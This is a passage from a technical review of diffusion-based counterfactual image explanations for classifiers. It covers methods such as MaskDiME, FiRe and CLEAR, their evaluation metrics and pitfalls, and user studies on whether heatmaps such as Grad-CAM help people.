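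(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If a single feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the edited pictures, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in the originals, the FID for that feature is (2 − 1.5)² + (1 − 1.2)² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A low FID means the edited pictures resemble real ones overall, but a few of them may still look wrong.

FID also favours methods that change few pixels, because each edited picture then shares most of its content with its original, which is in the comparison group. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID to correct this. They edit one half of the pictures, compare them with the other half, and average the result over ten random splits. For one version of ACE on the smile task, FID was 1.27 and sFID was 3.97.

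Counting changed attributes can penalise a good explanation. If a smile classifier also relies on lipstick, a counterfactual that changes both the mouth and the lipstick reveals more than one that changes only the mouth, but it gets a worse score. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore proposed the correlation difference:

CD = Σ_a |c_a − c′_a|

Here c_a is the correlation between smiling and attribute a in the labelled data, and c′_a is the correlation between the changes in smiling and in a when a method edits the pictures. DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and DiVE, with 100 search steps, changed 4.63, but their correlation differences were almost equal, at 2.30 and 2.36. This measure also has a weakness, because it compares the edits with patterns in the data rather than with what the classifier learned. A faithful method would therefore score badly on a classifier that ignores those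 patterns.

### Methods from 2026

Four methods published in 2026 try to make edits faster and more local. The first, *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a single estimate, as FastDiME does, and uses masks to make up for the poorer estimates. At each step, it selects the pixels where the gradient of the classifier's loss is largest, taking the top 5% for smiles or 10% for most other tasks, and widens the area slightly. It applies the guidance only in this area and fills the rest with the original picture plus the appropriate amount of noise. A second, smaller mask controls which edits appear in the clean version that the classifier sees.

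In tests on smiles, single estimates without masks gave a flip rate of 55.2% and an FID of 95.76. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100% but left visible artifacts, with an FID of 15.94. Adding a fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21, and masks that adapted at each step lowered it to 0.71. Because FID falls when more pixels stay unchanged, any mask that protects most of the picture would produce part of this improvement.

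FiRe, by Zeng and colleagues, keeps the noise level constant instead of moving from noisy to clean. It mixes 60% of the picture with 40% noise, then adjusts the result up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a specially trained model predicts the clean picture in one step. Areas the program has begun to edit remain open to further changes, so a half-finished smile doesn't disappear when the mask moves.

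FiRe stops as soon as the target probability reaches 0.85. Without this rule, the flip rate on larger portraits stayed at 99.9%, but the number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42 and the FID from 1.98 to 3.47. With 20% noise, FiRe could not change the images enough, and the flip rate was 87.3%. With 80% noise, the flip rate was still 99.9%, but the images became less realistic, with an FID of 12.6. FiRe is fast, but it needs a new prediction model for each dataset, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors.

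C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, adds a layer of named concepts to the diffusion model. To create a smile, the user sets the concept "smiling" from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then predicts the noise twice, once with this setting and once with the concepts it infers from the picture, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(with the new concepts) − w · ε(with the inferred concepts)

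With w = 3, predictions of 0.5 and 0.3 combine to give 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. A mask based on a classifier's gradients confines the edit, and the program pulls the rest of the picture back toward the original. Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on latent codes. C-VCE had a slightly lower flip rate (97.9% compared with 99.8%) but changed the pixels less, with a distance of 0.0156 compared with 0.0227.

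C-VCE uses the classifier to help locate the edit, but the chosen concept determines what the edit looks like. If a classifier recognised smiles by some other cue in the same area, C-VCE would still draw a smile. The resulting image would show that a smile is enough to change the classifier's answer, but not which cue the classifier normally uses.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, address two problems of latent methods. The first is that the classifier and the generator can pull in opposite directions. CLEAR uses a flow matching model, which predicts a direction v from the current noisy code toward a natural picture. It splits the classifier's guidance u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it. If the part along v points backward, CLEAR weakens it by a factor that depends on the angle between u and v:

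β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1

Suppose v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.32, so β is 0.63, and the adjusted guidance is (−0.37, 3). The adjustment shrinks the backward part of u from −1 to −0.37. Removing all of the backward part lowered the flip rate for smiles from 99.6% to 95.6%, and leaving it unchanged raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47.

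The second problem is that the autoencoder can alter parts of the picture that should stay the same. CLEAR corrects this by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside its mask. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* had instead adjusted the decoder for each picture, which CLEAR's paper criticises as slow.

CLEAR makes its mask with Grad-CAM. At each step, it makes a heatmap for the target class, keeps the brightest 5% of pixels for smiles or 30% for ImageNet photographs, and selects the largest connected region. Because the heatmap determines where the edit can go, an edit in the same place as a Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't independently confirm the heatmap. If Grad-CAM marks the wrong region, CLEAR may miss a smaller edit elsewhere. Using a single connected region also makes it hard to show that a classifier relies on cues in two opposite corners.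 MaskDiME and FiRe use other kinds of gradient heatmaps for their masks, so the first two concerns also apply to them.

### A comparison on portraits

The table compares six methods for explaining a DenseNet-121 classifier. Each method adds or removes smiles in portraits of 256 by 256 pixels from the CelebA-HQ collection. The figures for the older methods come from earlier papers that used the same test.

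| Method | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID | sFID | Run time (MaskDiME = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 97.0% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 18.1 | 27.7 | 23 |
| ACE (2023) | 95.0% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 20.2 | – |
| LDCE (2023) | – | 0.76 | 2.44 | 13.6 | 25.8 | – |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 99.4% | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1 |
| FiRe (2026) | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.98 | 17.9 | about 0.3 |
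| CLEAR (2026) | 99.6% | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.18 | 17.4 | 0.4 |

FiRe's run time isn't strictly comparable with CLEAR's because it comes from a test on smaller portraits, where FiRe took 6.37 minutes for 1,000 pictures. ACE's flip rate may be a lower limit, because Jeanneret and colleagues reported only that at least 95% of the edits succeeded. C-VCE is missing because Oueslati and colleagues used a different test.

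The three 2026 methods clearly improve on DiME in every column, but the differences among them are too small to rank them without error margins. MaskDiME's FID is 22% lower than ACE's, but its sFID is only 10% lower.

Smiles are easy to edit because the change is small and always in the same place. Turning a sorrel horse into a zebra, or the reverse, requires changing most of the animal. On this task, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the flip rate was 0% for DiME, 47.0% for one version of ACE, 57.8% for DVCE, 99.7% for MaskDiME and 99.9% for CLEAR. Guo and colleagues warn that gradients on ImageNet are noisy and can put MaskDiME's mask in the wrong place.

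A high flip rate doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because the classifier used to evaluate the edit also guided it. An image can contain both a visible change and an invisible pattern that is what actually causes the classifier to switch classes. Bender and Morik test for this with a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first. They count an edit only if both classifiers switch to the target class, since a pattern tuned to the first network's weights should fail to change the second's prediction.

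Bender and Morik applied this test to a ResNet-18 that had learned to recognise blond hair from pictures in which gender almost always predicted whether the hair was blond. By this stricter count, the flip rate was 20.0% for DiME, 26.5% for ACE, 12.0% for FastDiME and 42.0% for their own DiDAE. SCE, a slower method that follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, reached 92.0%. The low figures don't prove that most of the edits were adversarial, because the second classifier may not have imitated the first perfectly, and some edits may have failed to change even the first classifier's answer. Readers can't check the latter because the paper gives no ordinary flip rates for this task.

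## Where counterfactual images mislead

A counterfactual image that changes a classifier's answer shows that the edit as a whole was enough to do so for that picture. It doesn't show that every visible change mattered, that no smaller edit would have worked, or that the classifier usually relies on the features that changed.

Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into "under 40" and "40 or over", and a positive score means "40 or over". A generator gives a clean-shaven man a beard and also darkens the lighting, and the answer changes. Most viewers would conclude that the beard made him look older to the classifier. Reverting each change separately tests this:

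| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 | under 40 |
| Beard and darker lighting | +1.0 | 40 or over |
| Beard reverted, darker lighting kept | +0.9 | 40 or over |
| Lighting reverted, beard kept | −0.9 | under 40 |

The lighting accounts for 1.9 of the 2 points, and the beard hardly matters. The edit was also larger than necessary. If the score rises evenly as the picture gets darker, a little over half of the darkening would have been enough. Lighting may still make no difference to most of the classifier's decisions, because the same darkening would not change the answer for a portrait with a score of −6. To find out, one would have to darken many portraits and count how many answers change.

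Reverting changes one at a time can also mislead. If the score were +0.5 with only the beard and +0.6 with only the darker lighting, undoing either change would leave the new answer in place, and both would look irrelevant. A full test must cover every combination, which takes 1,024 pictures for ten changes. Some changes are hard to undo separately. Pasting the original chin back into the darkened face removes the beard but leaves a bright patch, which may affect the classifier.

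### Traits that change together

Generators learn which traits occur together in their training pictures. If most bearded men in those pictures appear in dim light, a generator may darken a portrait whenever it adds a beard.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, studied a blond-hair classifier whose training data tied hair colour to gender in 98% of the portraits. They edited portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, which moves every latent code in the same direction for a given classifier. A single edit changed hair colour, gender and makeup. Of the edits that changed the classifier's prediction, 95.4% also changed the prediction of a second network trained to imitate it. Most of the changed predictions therefore probably came from visible changes, but a viewer cannot tell which ones were responsible.

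The classifier may cause part of this. If it has learned to use gender and makeup as well as hair colour, a faithful edit could change all three. Bender and colleagues give this explanation for methods that use one direction per classifier, but their experiment doesn't separate the classifier's effect from the generator's.

Without labels, nothing guarantees that a generator will separate traits correctly. Bender and Morik illustrate this with pictures of a square in different positions. A model can describe the position with one number for left and right and another for up and down, or with one number for each diagonal. Both descriptions fit the pictures equally well, but with the second, changing either number moves the square both sideways and vertically. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, acknowledge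 the general problem that the hidden factors behind a picture usually cannot be identified.

DiDAE addresses entanglement by editing along one learned direction at a time. To measure the benefit, Bender and colleagues used the edited pictures to repair the classifier. A teacher, which can be a person or a more reliable classifier, checks each picture that changed the answer. If the hair colour is still the same, the picture joins the training data under its original label, so that the classifier learns to ignore whatever did change. The gain is the share of errors that retraining removes:

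gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

For example, an improvement from 60% to 70% is a gain of 25%. On the blond-hair classifier, the average gain was 35.5% with DiDAE and 5.0% with the diffusion autoencoder, although the diffusion autoencoder's gain varied widely between runs.

DiDAE doesn't always isolate a single trait either. Bender and colleagues also applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Edits along a direction labelled "tracks" often redrew the whole scene and left an empty railway line, which the classifier classified as a freight car.

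### Features missing from the edits

Counterfactual images can only reveal features that the generator can draw. If a smile classifier relies on a watermark but the generator was trained on images without watermarks, the edits will change something else, such as the mouth.

Many edits that are predicted to flip a classifier's answer fail to do so once they are drawn as pictures. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats and planted jets of water as a shortcut. DiDAE first uses a linear model to predict which changes to the latent code will flip the classifier, then draws the pictures. The linear model predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction, but only 109 of the finished pictures changed the real classifier's answer, and 92 of those had also changed in the intended direction. For another direction, labelled "hertfordshire", the count fell from 309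 predicted flips to 4.

The final check prevents false discoveries such as "hertfordshire", which would otherwise have ranked second. But it can't recover features that the generator draws badly. When a direction has few confirmed flips, the classifier may ignore it, the generator may be unable to render it, or the linear model may have misjudged it.

Sometimes the generator can draw the feature the classifier uses, but the search doesn't find it. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to judge the brightness of a small square. The brightness of the background predicted the label so well that the classifier learned to use the background instead. The researchers measured how often each method's edits changed this dominant feature, relative to how often it dominated the decision. The ratio was 0%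 for DiME, 7.4% for FastDiME, 36.7% for ACE and 103.9% for SCE.

All four methods used the same type of diffusion model, so the generator was probably not the obstacle. Bender and colleagues think the other searches got stuck where small changes barely affect the classifier's score. SCE's flip rate fell from 100% to 2% without the smoothed copy of the classifier that it follows.

### Changes too faint to see

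Some edits change the classifier's prediction through a pattern that people can't see. The 2025 study tested for such patterns with a second network, as Bender and Morik did. The table covers three classifiers. The first learned to detect smiles from ordinary portraits, and the second from portraits in which a copyright tag tended to appear with one of the two labels. The third learned to detect cancer from tissue samples, where all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

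| Task | Method | Flip rate | Flips that also work on the second network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | – |
| Smiles | DiME | 100% | 91.0% | – |
| Smiles | FastDiME | 100% | 78.0% | – |
| Smiles | SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | – |
| Smiles with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| Smiles with tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Smiles with tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
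| Smiles with tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Tissue | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 22.0% |

On the portraits with the tag, DiME flipped the classifier's prediction 88.5% of the time, but only about 11% of all its edits worked on both networks. Its good result on ordinary smiles did not predict this. On the tissue samples, ranking the methods by flip rate gave almost the reverse of ranking them by how much they improved the classifier. DiME had the highest flip rate and made the classifier slightly worse, while SCE had the lowest and improved it most.

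The 2026 study also clarifies Bender and Morik's test on blond hair, in which only 20% of DiME's edits flipped both networks. It reports that DiME flipped the original classifier for about 98% of the portraits, but only 19.9% of those flips also worked on the second network. Failures to flip the original classifier therefore explain almost none of the low success rate.

*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests for invisible patterns by blurring the edited picture, which should destroy fine patterns but leave meaningful changes intact. On handwritten digits, blurring reduced the flip rate from 100% to 61% for ExpGAN and to 79% for C3LT, two earlier methods. The paper's own method, Mirror-CFE, kept a 99% flip rate. It moves the classifier's internal features across the boundary between two classes and trains a decoder to draw the result.

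The blur test misses some adversarial edits. On pictures of blood cells, 99% of the edits made by PGD, an ordinary adversarial attack, still worked after blurring. The figure was also 99% for Mirror-CFE's smallest edits, although Chowdhury and colleagues judged the one example they show to be adversarial. Blurring can also create flips. For a method called REVISE, it raised the share of blood cells assigned to the target class from 11% to 37%.

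Checking with a second network can also fail to catch such edits, because some patterns fool both networks. On blond hair, 96.5% of the SCE images that flipped the first network's prediction also flipped the second's, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE. But SCE often painted masks and textures onto the faces, and its gain was only 23.4%.

Filtering edits through a generator removes much of the residue. When Bender and colleagues removed this filter from SCE in the experiment with squares, the share of flips that worked on the second network fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

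### Several edits for one decision

In the 2025 study, one blond-hair classifier changed its answer to "not blond" when SCE either darkened a person's hair or added a beard. Someone who saw only the hair edit would think the classifier was sound, but the beard edit suggests that it used gender. Both edits are correct, and with many methods the random starting noise determines which one the user sees.

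SCE therefore makes several edits and prevents each new one from repeating the changes in the earlier ones. Bender and colleagues measure the diversity of two edits by comparing how they change 40 facial traits:

diversity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists of changes

Two edits score 0 if they change the same traits in the same proportions, and 1 if they change entirely different traits. On the blond-hair classifier, SCE averaged 0.76, DiME 0.52, ACE 0.47 and FastDiME 0.39.

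SCE separates changes by where they appear in the image, so it works poorly when two features overlap. Hair colour and gender, for example, both affect large parts of a portrait. On the 2026 classifier, which was trained on data where the two were correlated, SCE's diversity was 0.23, compared with 0.72 for DiDAE.

More diverse edits don't always help much with repair. In the experiment with squares, removing SCE's block on repeated changes lowered its diversity from 0.96 to 0.07 but its gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%. Even a complete set of edits would show only which changes can flip a decision, not how often the classifier relies on each.

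### Edits that paint in the target class

Rodríguez and colleagues call a counterfactual trivial if it only exaggerates or removes the trait that the classifier is supposed to recognise. If a smile classifier misses a smile, widening the smile may correct the answer, but it doesn't explain the mistake. If changing the person's skin colour also corrects the answer, that edit reveals a bias. A trivial edit can be faithful to the classifier, but it cannot rule out a shortcut, because the classifier may respond to both the mouth and a watermark.

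Their method, DiVE, estimates how strongly each number in the latent code influences the classifier. For a classifier with two classes, the measure works out as

influence of number k = average of P(1 − P) · (∂S/∂z_k)²

where P is the probability of one class, S is its score before conversion to a probability, and z_k is the number in the code. Suppose P is 0.5 and the score has a slope of 4 for a number that controls the smile and 1 for a number that controls hair colour. Their influences are 4 and 0.25. DiVE can then hold the smile fixed and change the hair. To lower the score by 2, it must change the hair number by 2, whereas a change of 0.5 in the smile number would have been enough. Avoiding trivial edits therefore means accepting larger ones.

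The approach assumes that the most influential numbers control the trait in the class name. If the classifier relies mainly on a shortcut, those numbers may control the shortcut instead, and holding them fixed would hide it.

Trivial edits were also among the most effective in the 2026 study. For a classifier that told crocodiles from lizards, the two directions that changed the animal produced more confirmed flips than the three that changed its surroundings. A method that showed only the most effective edit would not have revealed that the classifier used the background. Retraining on edits along the background directions raised the average accuracy across groups from 57% to 64%.

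For the freight-car classifier, a direction that altered the body of the car ranked first, above those that altered railway tracks and graffiti. Retraining on the track edits raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. Relying on tracks had caused few errors before retraining. Among pictures with tracks, the classifier had misjudged only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars.

### High scores for a wrong explanation

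Counterfactual images can score well on both flip rate and realism when the explanation is wrong, because neither measure compares the edit with what the classifier uses. Flip rate measures only how often the edits change the classifier's answer, and FID measures realism by comparing the edited pictures with real ones. In the invented example, the picture of the bearded man in dim light would score well on both, although most viewers would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

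On an age task, CLEAR had a flip rate of 100% and the best FID of the methods Zeng and colleagues compared. They also measured identity preservation and unwanted changes to other traits, but not whether the edited images also flip a second network's prediction. The results show that CLEAR's edits are effective and realistic, but not which part of each edit changed the prediction.

A small distance between the counterfactual and the original can also mislead. In Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison, two older methods, REVISE and CEM, often had the best scores for closeness and realism. The researchers suspect adversarial edits are the reason. A simpler explanation may also apply. The two methods reached the target class for only 2% to 19% of the pictures, and a picture that hardly changes stays close to the original and looks realistic.

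Bender and colleagues consider the gain the most informative measure because it depends on accuracy on real pictures. They argue that a classifier learns nothing from meaningless edits, so they cannot raise the gain. This is not certain, because retraining on adversarial pictures under their original labels is known to make classifiers more robust and can also change their accuracy. The gain also depends on the teacher. On blond hair, it fell from 32.7% to 20.9% when the teacher judged whole directions instead of single pictures. Because the gain is an average over a set of edits, a high gain doesn't prove that any particular picture is a faithful explanation.

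### The classifier and the patient

Chowdhury and colleagues introduce counterfactual explanations by asking what a patient's brain scan would show if the patient had a certain disease. Editing a scan until a classifier changes its answer addresses a different question. Kina and Petersen's network, for example, relied on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, so erasing the drain from an X-ray could change its answer to "no collapsed lung". The edited image would correctly show how the network behaves, but removing the drain from the patient would not cure the lung.

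Showing the same patient without a disease requires knowing what the disease affects. A lung collapse changes the lung and leads doctors to insert a drain, but it doesn't change the shape of the ribs. Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier work in which an autoencoder could approximate counterfactual images once researchers had specified a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. DiVE has no such graph and assumes that independent factors produce the image, but a disease and its treatment aren't independent.

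The word "causal" can hide this difference. When Bender and colleagues call a flip causally verified, they mean that changing the classifier's input changed its answer. This is evidence about what caused the classifier's answer, not about causes within the patient. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses a term that can confuse readers in the opposite direction. It calls an edit a "false" counterfactual if the smile classifier's answer changes because a watermark has become more opaque while the mouth stays the same. Such an edit still correctly shows that the classifier responds to the watermark.

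In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a method that gradually replaces features of an image's current class with features of a target class. The standard version stops once the classifier changes its prediction, while the version they call reliable goes on adding features of the target class. They trained a classifier to sort galaxies into ten types, using only a fifth of the available training pictures, and then added the edited pictures to the training data, labelled with the target class.

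| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fifth of the pictures | 81.1% |
| The same, plus standard counterfactuals | 79.7% |
| The same, plus reliable counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| All the pictures | 85.3% |

The standard edits changed the classifier's prediction, but it seems they often didn't make the image show a different type of galaxy, so many of the new labels were probably wrong. The reliable edits made better training examples, but they explain the classifier's prediction less precisely because they include changes that weren't necessary to switch it. On handwritten digits, the extra step increased the average relative change in stroke area from 17% to 23%.

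Even the reliable version learns what each class of galaxy looks like only from the classifier's own predictions. If a classifier used a hospital's staining colours to detect cancer, the method could add those colours to an image of healthy tissue and present the result as a typical tumour.

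## Whether heatmaps help people

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested whether heatmaps help people choose the better of two models, predict a model's answers, decide whether an answer is right, or diagnose patients. The results vary with the task and with what the comparison group saw instead of heatmaps.

### Recognising a class and choosing a model

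Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first, 43 workers saw visualizations of photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each visualization explained. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, while guessing would give 50%. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, another method that shows fine detail, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

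Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap therefore helped the workers tell the classes apart. But they only had to name the class being explained, which they could do without understanding why the network gave it a high score.

In the second study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. They saw one visualization from each network for photographs that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. The paper gives no significance test for either study.

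Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which later failed the randomization tests, as did Guided Backpropagation. The workers preferred VGG-16 with either method. They may have judged partly by how the pictures looked, which depends on a network's design as well as its training. Showing the workers visualizations from untrained copies of both networks would have tested this.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine learning experience two tasks that had correct answers. In the first, participants compared two networks meant to detect trains and buses, one trained on correct labels and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as trains and buses. After 32 examples, participants answered 15 questions about which network would do better, 12 of them about single pictures.

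The second task was counterfactual simulation, or predicting the network's answer on an altered picture. Participants saw a picture, the network's answer and a copy of the picture with a large region blurred, then said whether the answer would be different for the copy.

Some participants saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too. The researchers tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an "oracle", an artificial heatmap whose simple patterns revealed the right answer to most questions.

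| Heatmap | Shown with | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | examples | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | examples | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | examples | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

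No heatmap produced a significant change after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But the study was small and can't rule out a useful gain. Its confidence intervals extend about ten percentage points either way, and its percentages are consistent with only six people per condition.

Even participants who could see the oracle while answering got about a quarter of the questions wrong in one task and a third in the other. Their descriptions showed that they interpreted its simple patterns in very different ways.

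Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but their figures support this only for the oracle heatmaps in the first task. In that task, 41.7% of people with oracle heatmaps mentioned how the networks treated cars, compared with 16.7% of people without heatmaps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, people with heatmaps gave worse descriptions. Of those without heatmaps, 83.3% noticed that blurring didn't change the answer when the network had seen no train or bus, compared with 33.3% of oracle users and 12.5% of the other heatmap users. One person who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps thought the network looked for streaks of similar colour.

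### Predicting the model's answers

In forward simulation, people study examples of a model's answers and then predict its answers for new pictures. The reasoning is that someone who understands the model's rules should be able to apply them.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested 64 people with a technical background on this task. For each of 14 pictures, they saw 12 similar examples and then predicted whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse. Half of the participants saw heatmaps with the examples, and half saw the network's scores. These halves overlapped, so the four groups saw heatmaps, scores, both or neither. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not Grad-CAM.

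People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a difference of less than one answer out of 14. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants. Showing the scores made no significant difference.

Participants in all groups struggled to foresee the network's mistakes. They correctly predicted its answer for 79.4% of the pictures in which it correctly found the animal, but only 46.9% when it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed an animal. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features participants named were things a heatmap can highlight, compared with 54.6% without. Noticing more of these features evidently didn't help them much in predicting the network's answers.

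Colin and colleagues ran a larger version with three pairs of classes. For each pair, they divided about 240 people into eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw a different kind of heatmap, a seventh saw no heatmaps, and an eighth saw a control map that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The new pictures had no heatmaps, so participants could not infer the answer from the highlighting.

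The researchers measured the benefit as

utility = accuracy with heatmaps / accuracy without heatmaps

so that 1 means no benefit. The table gives averages over the three rounds.

| Classes | No heatmap | Grad-CAM | Utility of Grad-CAM | Methods significantly better than no heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 | Grad-CAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 1.10 | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients |
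| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.90 | None |

The control map had utilities of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the gains didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

For huskies and wolves, the researchers deliberately trained the classifier on biased pictures so it relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the pictures shown to people, so knowing the animals helped little. A heatmap on the snow revealed the rule almost immediately, and people could easily recognise snow in the next picture. Grad-CAM users were already right 77.6% of the time after the first five examples.

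The foxes were a harder case, because a heatmap that marks the ears of both species doesn't show which feature of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues described this as a difference between "where" and "what", and tested this explanation against two other possible reasons for the failure.

They first considered faithfulness, measured by deletion scores. The heatmaps for the foxes did not score unusually badly, and across the three datasets, methods with better deletion scores were if anything slightly less useful. They then considered complexity, measured by how much a standard image format could compress the heatmaps. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the pattern was unclear for leaves, and complexity couldn't explain the failure with foxes.

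They also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a measure that approximates human judgement. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped. For the foxes, the regions were very alike with every method. This fits the idea that people were missing the "what", but with only three datasets, any other difference between the foxes and the rest could also explain the pattern.

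Explanations should help if they supply information that people lack about what the classifier responds to. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an explanation with 465 people and the same procedure. The method finds the features behind a prediction and marks the regions, such as a fox's ears, that switch a feature off when blurred. Its utility was 1.25 for huskies and wolves and 1.10 for otters and beavers, but it didn't help with the two foxes (0.98). Neither did two older methods that explain predictions through concepts.

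This counts somewhat against the idea that missing information about the "what" was the main obstacle, but the test did not closely repeat the earlier study. People without explanations predicted about 86% of the fox answers correctly, compared with 60% in the earlier study, so explanations had much less room to help. The test also had no Grad-CAM group.

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) replace the heatmap with a simple sketch of the important parts of a face, emphasising, for example, a raised eyebrow. They report that people interpreted the sketches faster than heatmaps when the model was recognising facial expressions. However, a separate process draws the sketch and adjusts it to match both the photograph and the predicted label. A convincing sketch may therefore show features typical of the expression instead of the features the model used.

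### Deciding whether an answer is right

Most users of a classifier want to know whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34. About half of them judged labels for everyday ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged labels for pictures of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and each person also saw either one kind of explanation or none.

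Besides Grad-CAM, the researchers tested extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score. One control group saw maps from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class whose classifier features were most similar to those of the picture being classified.

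| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference, and the similar pictures worked significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the similar pictures. Grad-CAM's drop of about one percentage point was not significant, so the finding of harm doesn't extend to Grad-CAM.

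These figures come from test sets with an unusually large share of wrong labels, including some caused by adversarial attacks. The researchers also estimated accuracy for ordinary pictures by weighting easy and hard cases according to how often they occur. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. But people who saw the map of the most prominent object, which contains no information about the classifier, also beat the program by at least about six points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object, or from making people more sceptical, since users of that map rejected labels more often than others did.

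On ordinary dog pictures, people shown heatmaps did worse than the program, which was right 81.1% of the time. People shown only confidence scores also did worse, so the heatmaps were not the main reason. Most participants knew too little about dog breeds and overruled the program's correct answers. People shown similar training pictures did slightly better than the program, at 82.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest why examples can work better than heatmaps. In one case, the classifier mistook another bird for a lorikeet. Training pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the misclassified bird lacked, whereas a heatmap tends to mark the bird whether the label is right or wrong. With similar dog breeds, though, people couldn't see the difference in the examples either. On dog pictures altered by an adversarial attack, both heatmaps and examples tended to make people agree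 with the wrong label.

The gap also appeared among machine learning experts. Of 11 researchers judging ImageNet photographs, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time. The groups are small, and even if all 330 answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

### Clinical decisions

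A doctor who uses a classifier also has her own knowledge of the patient. Ideally, an explanation would help her ignore the classifier when it relies on something irrelevant.

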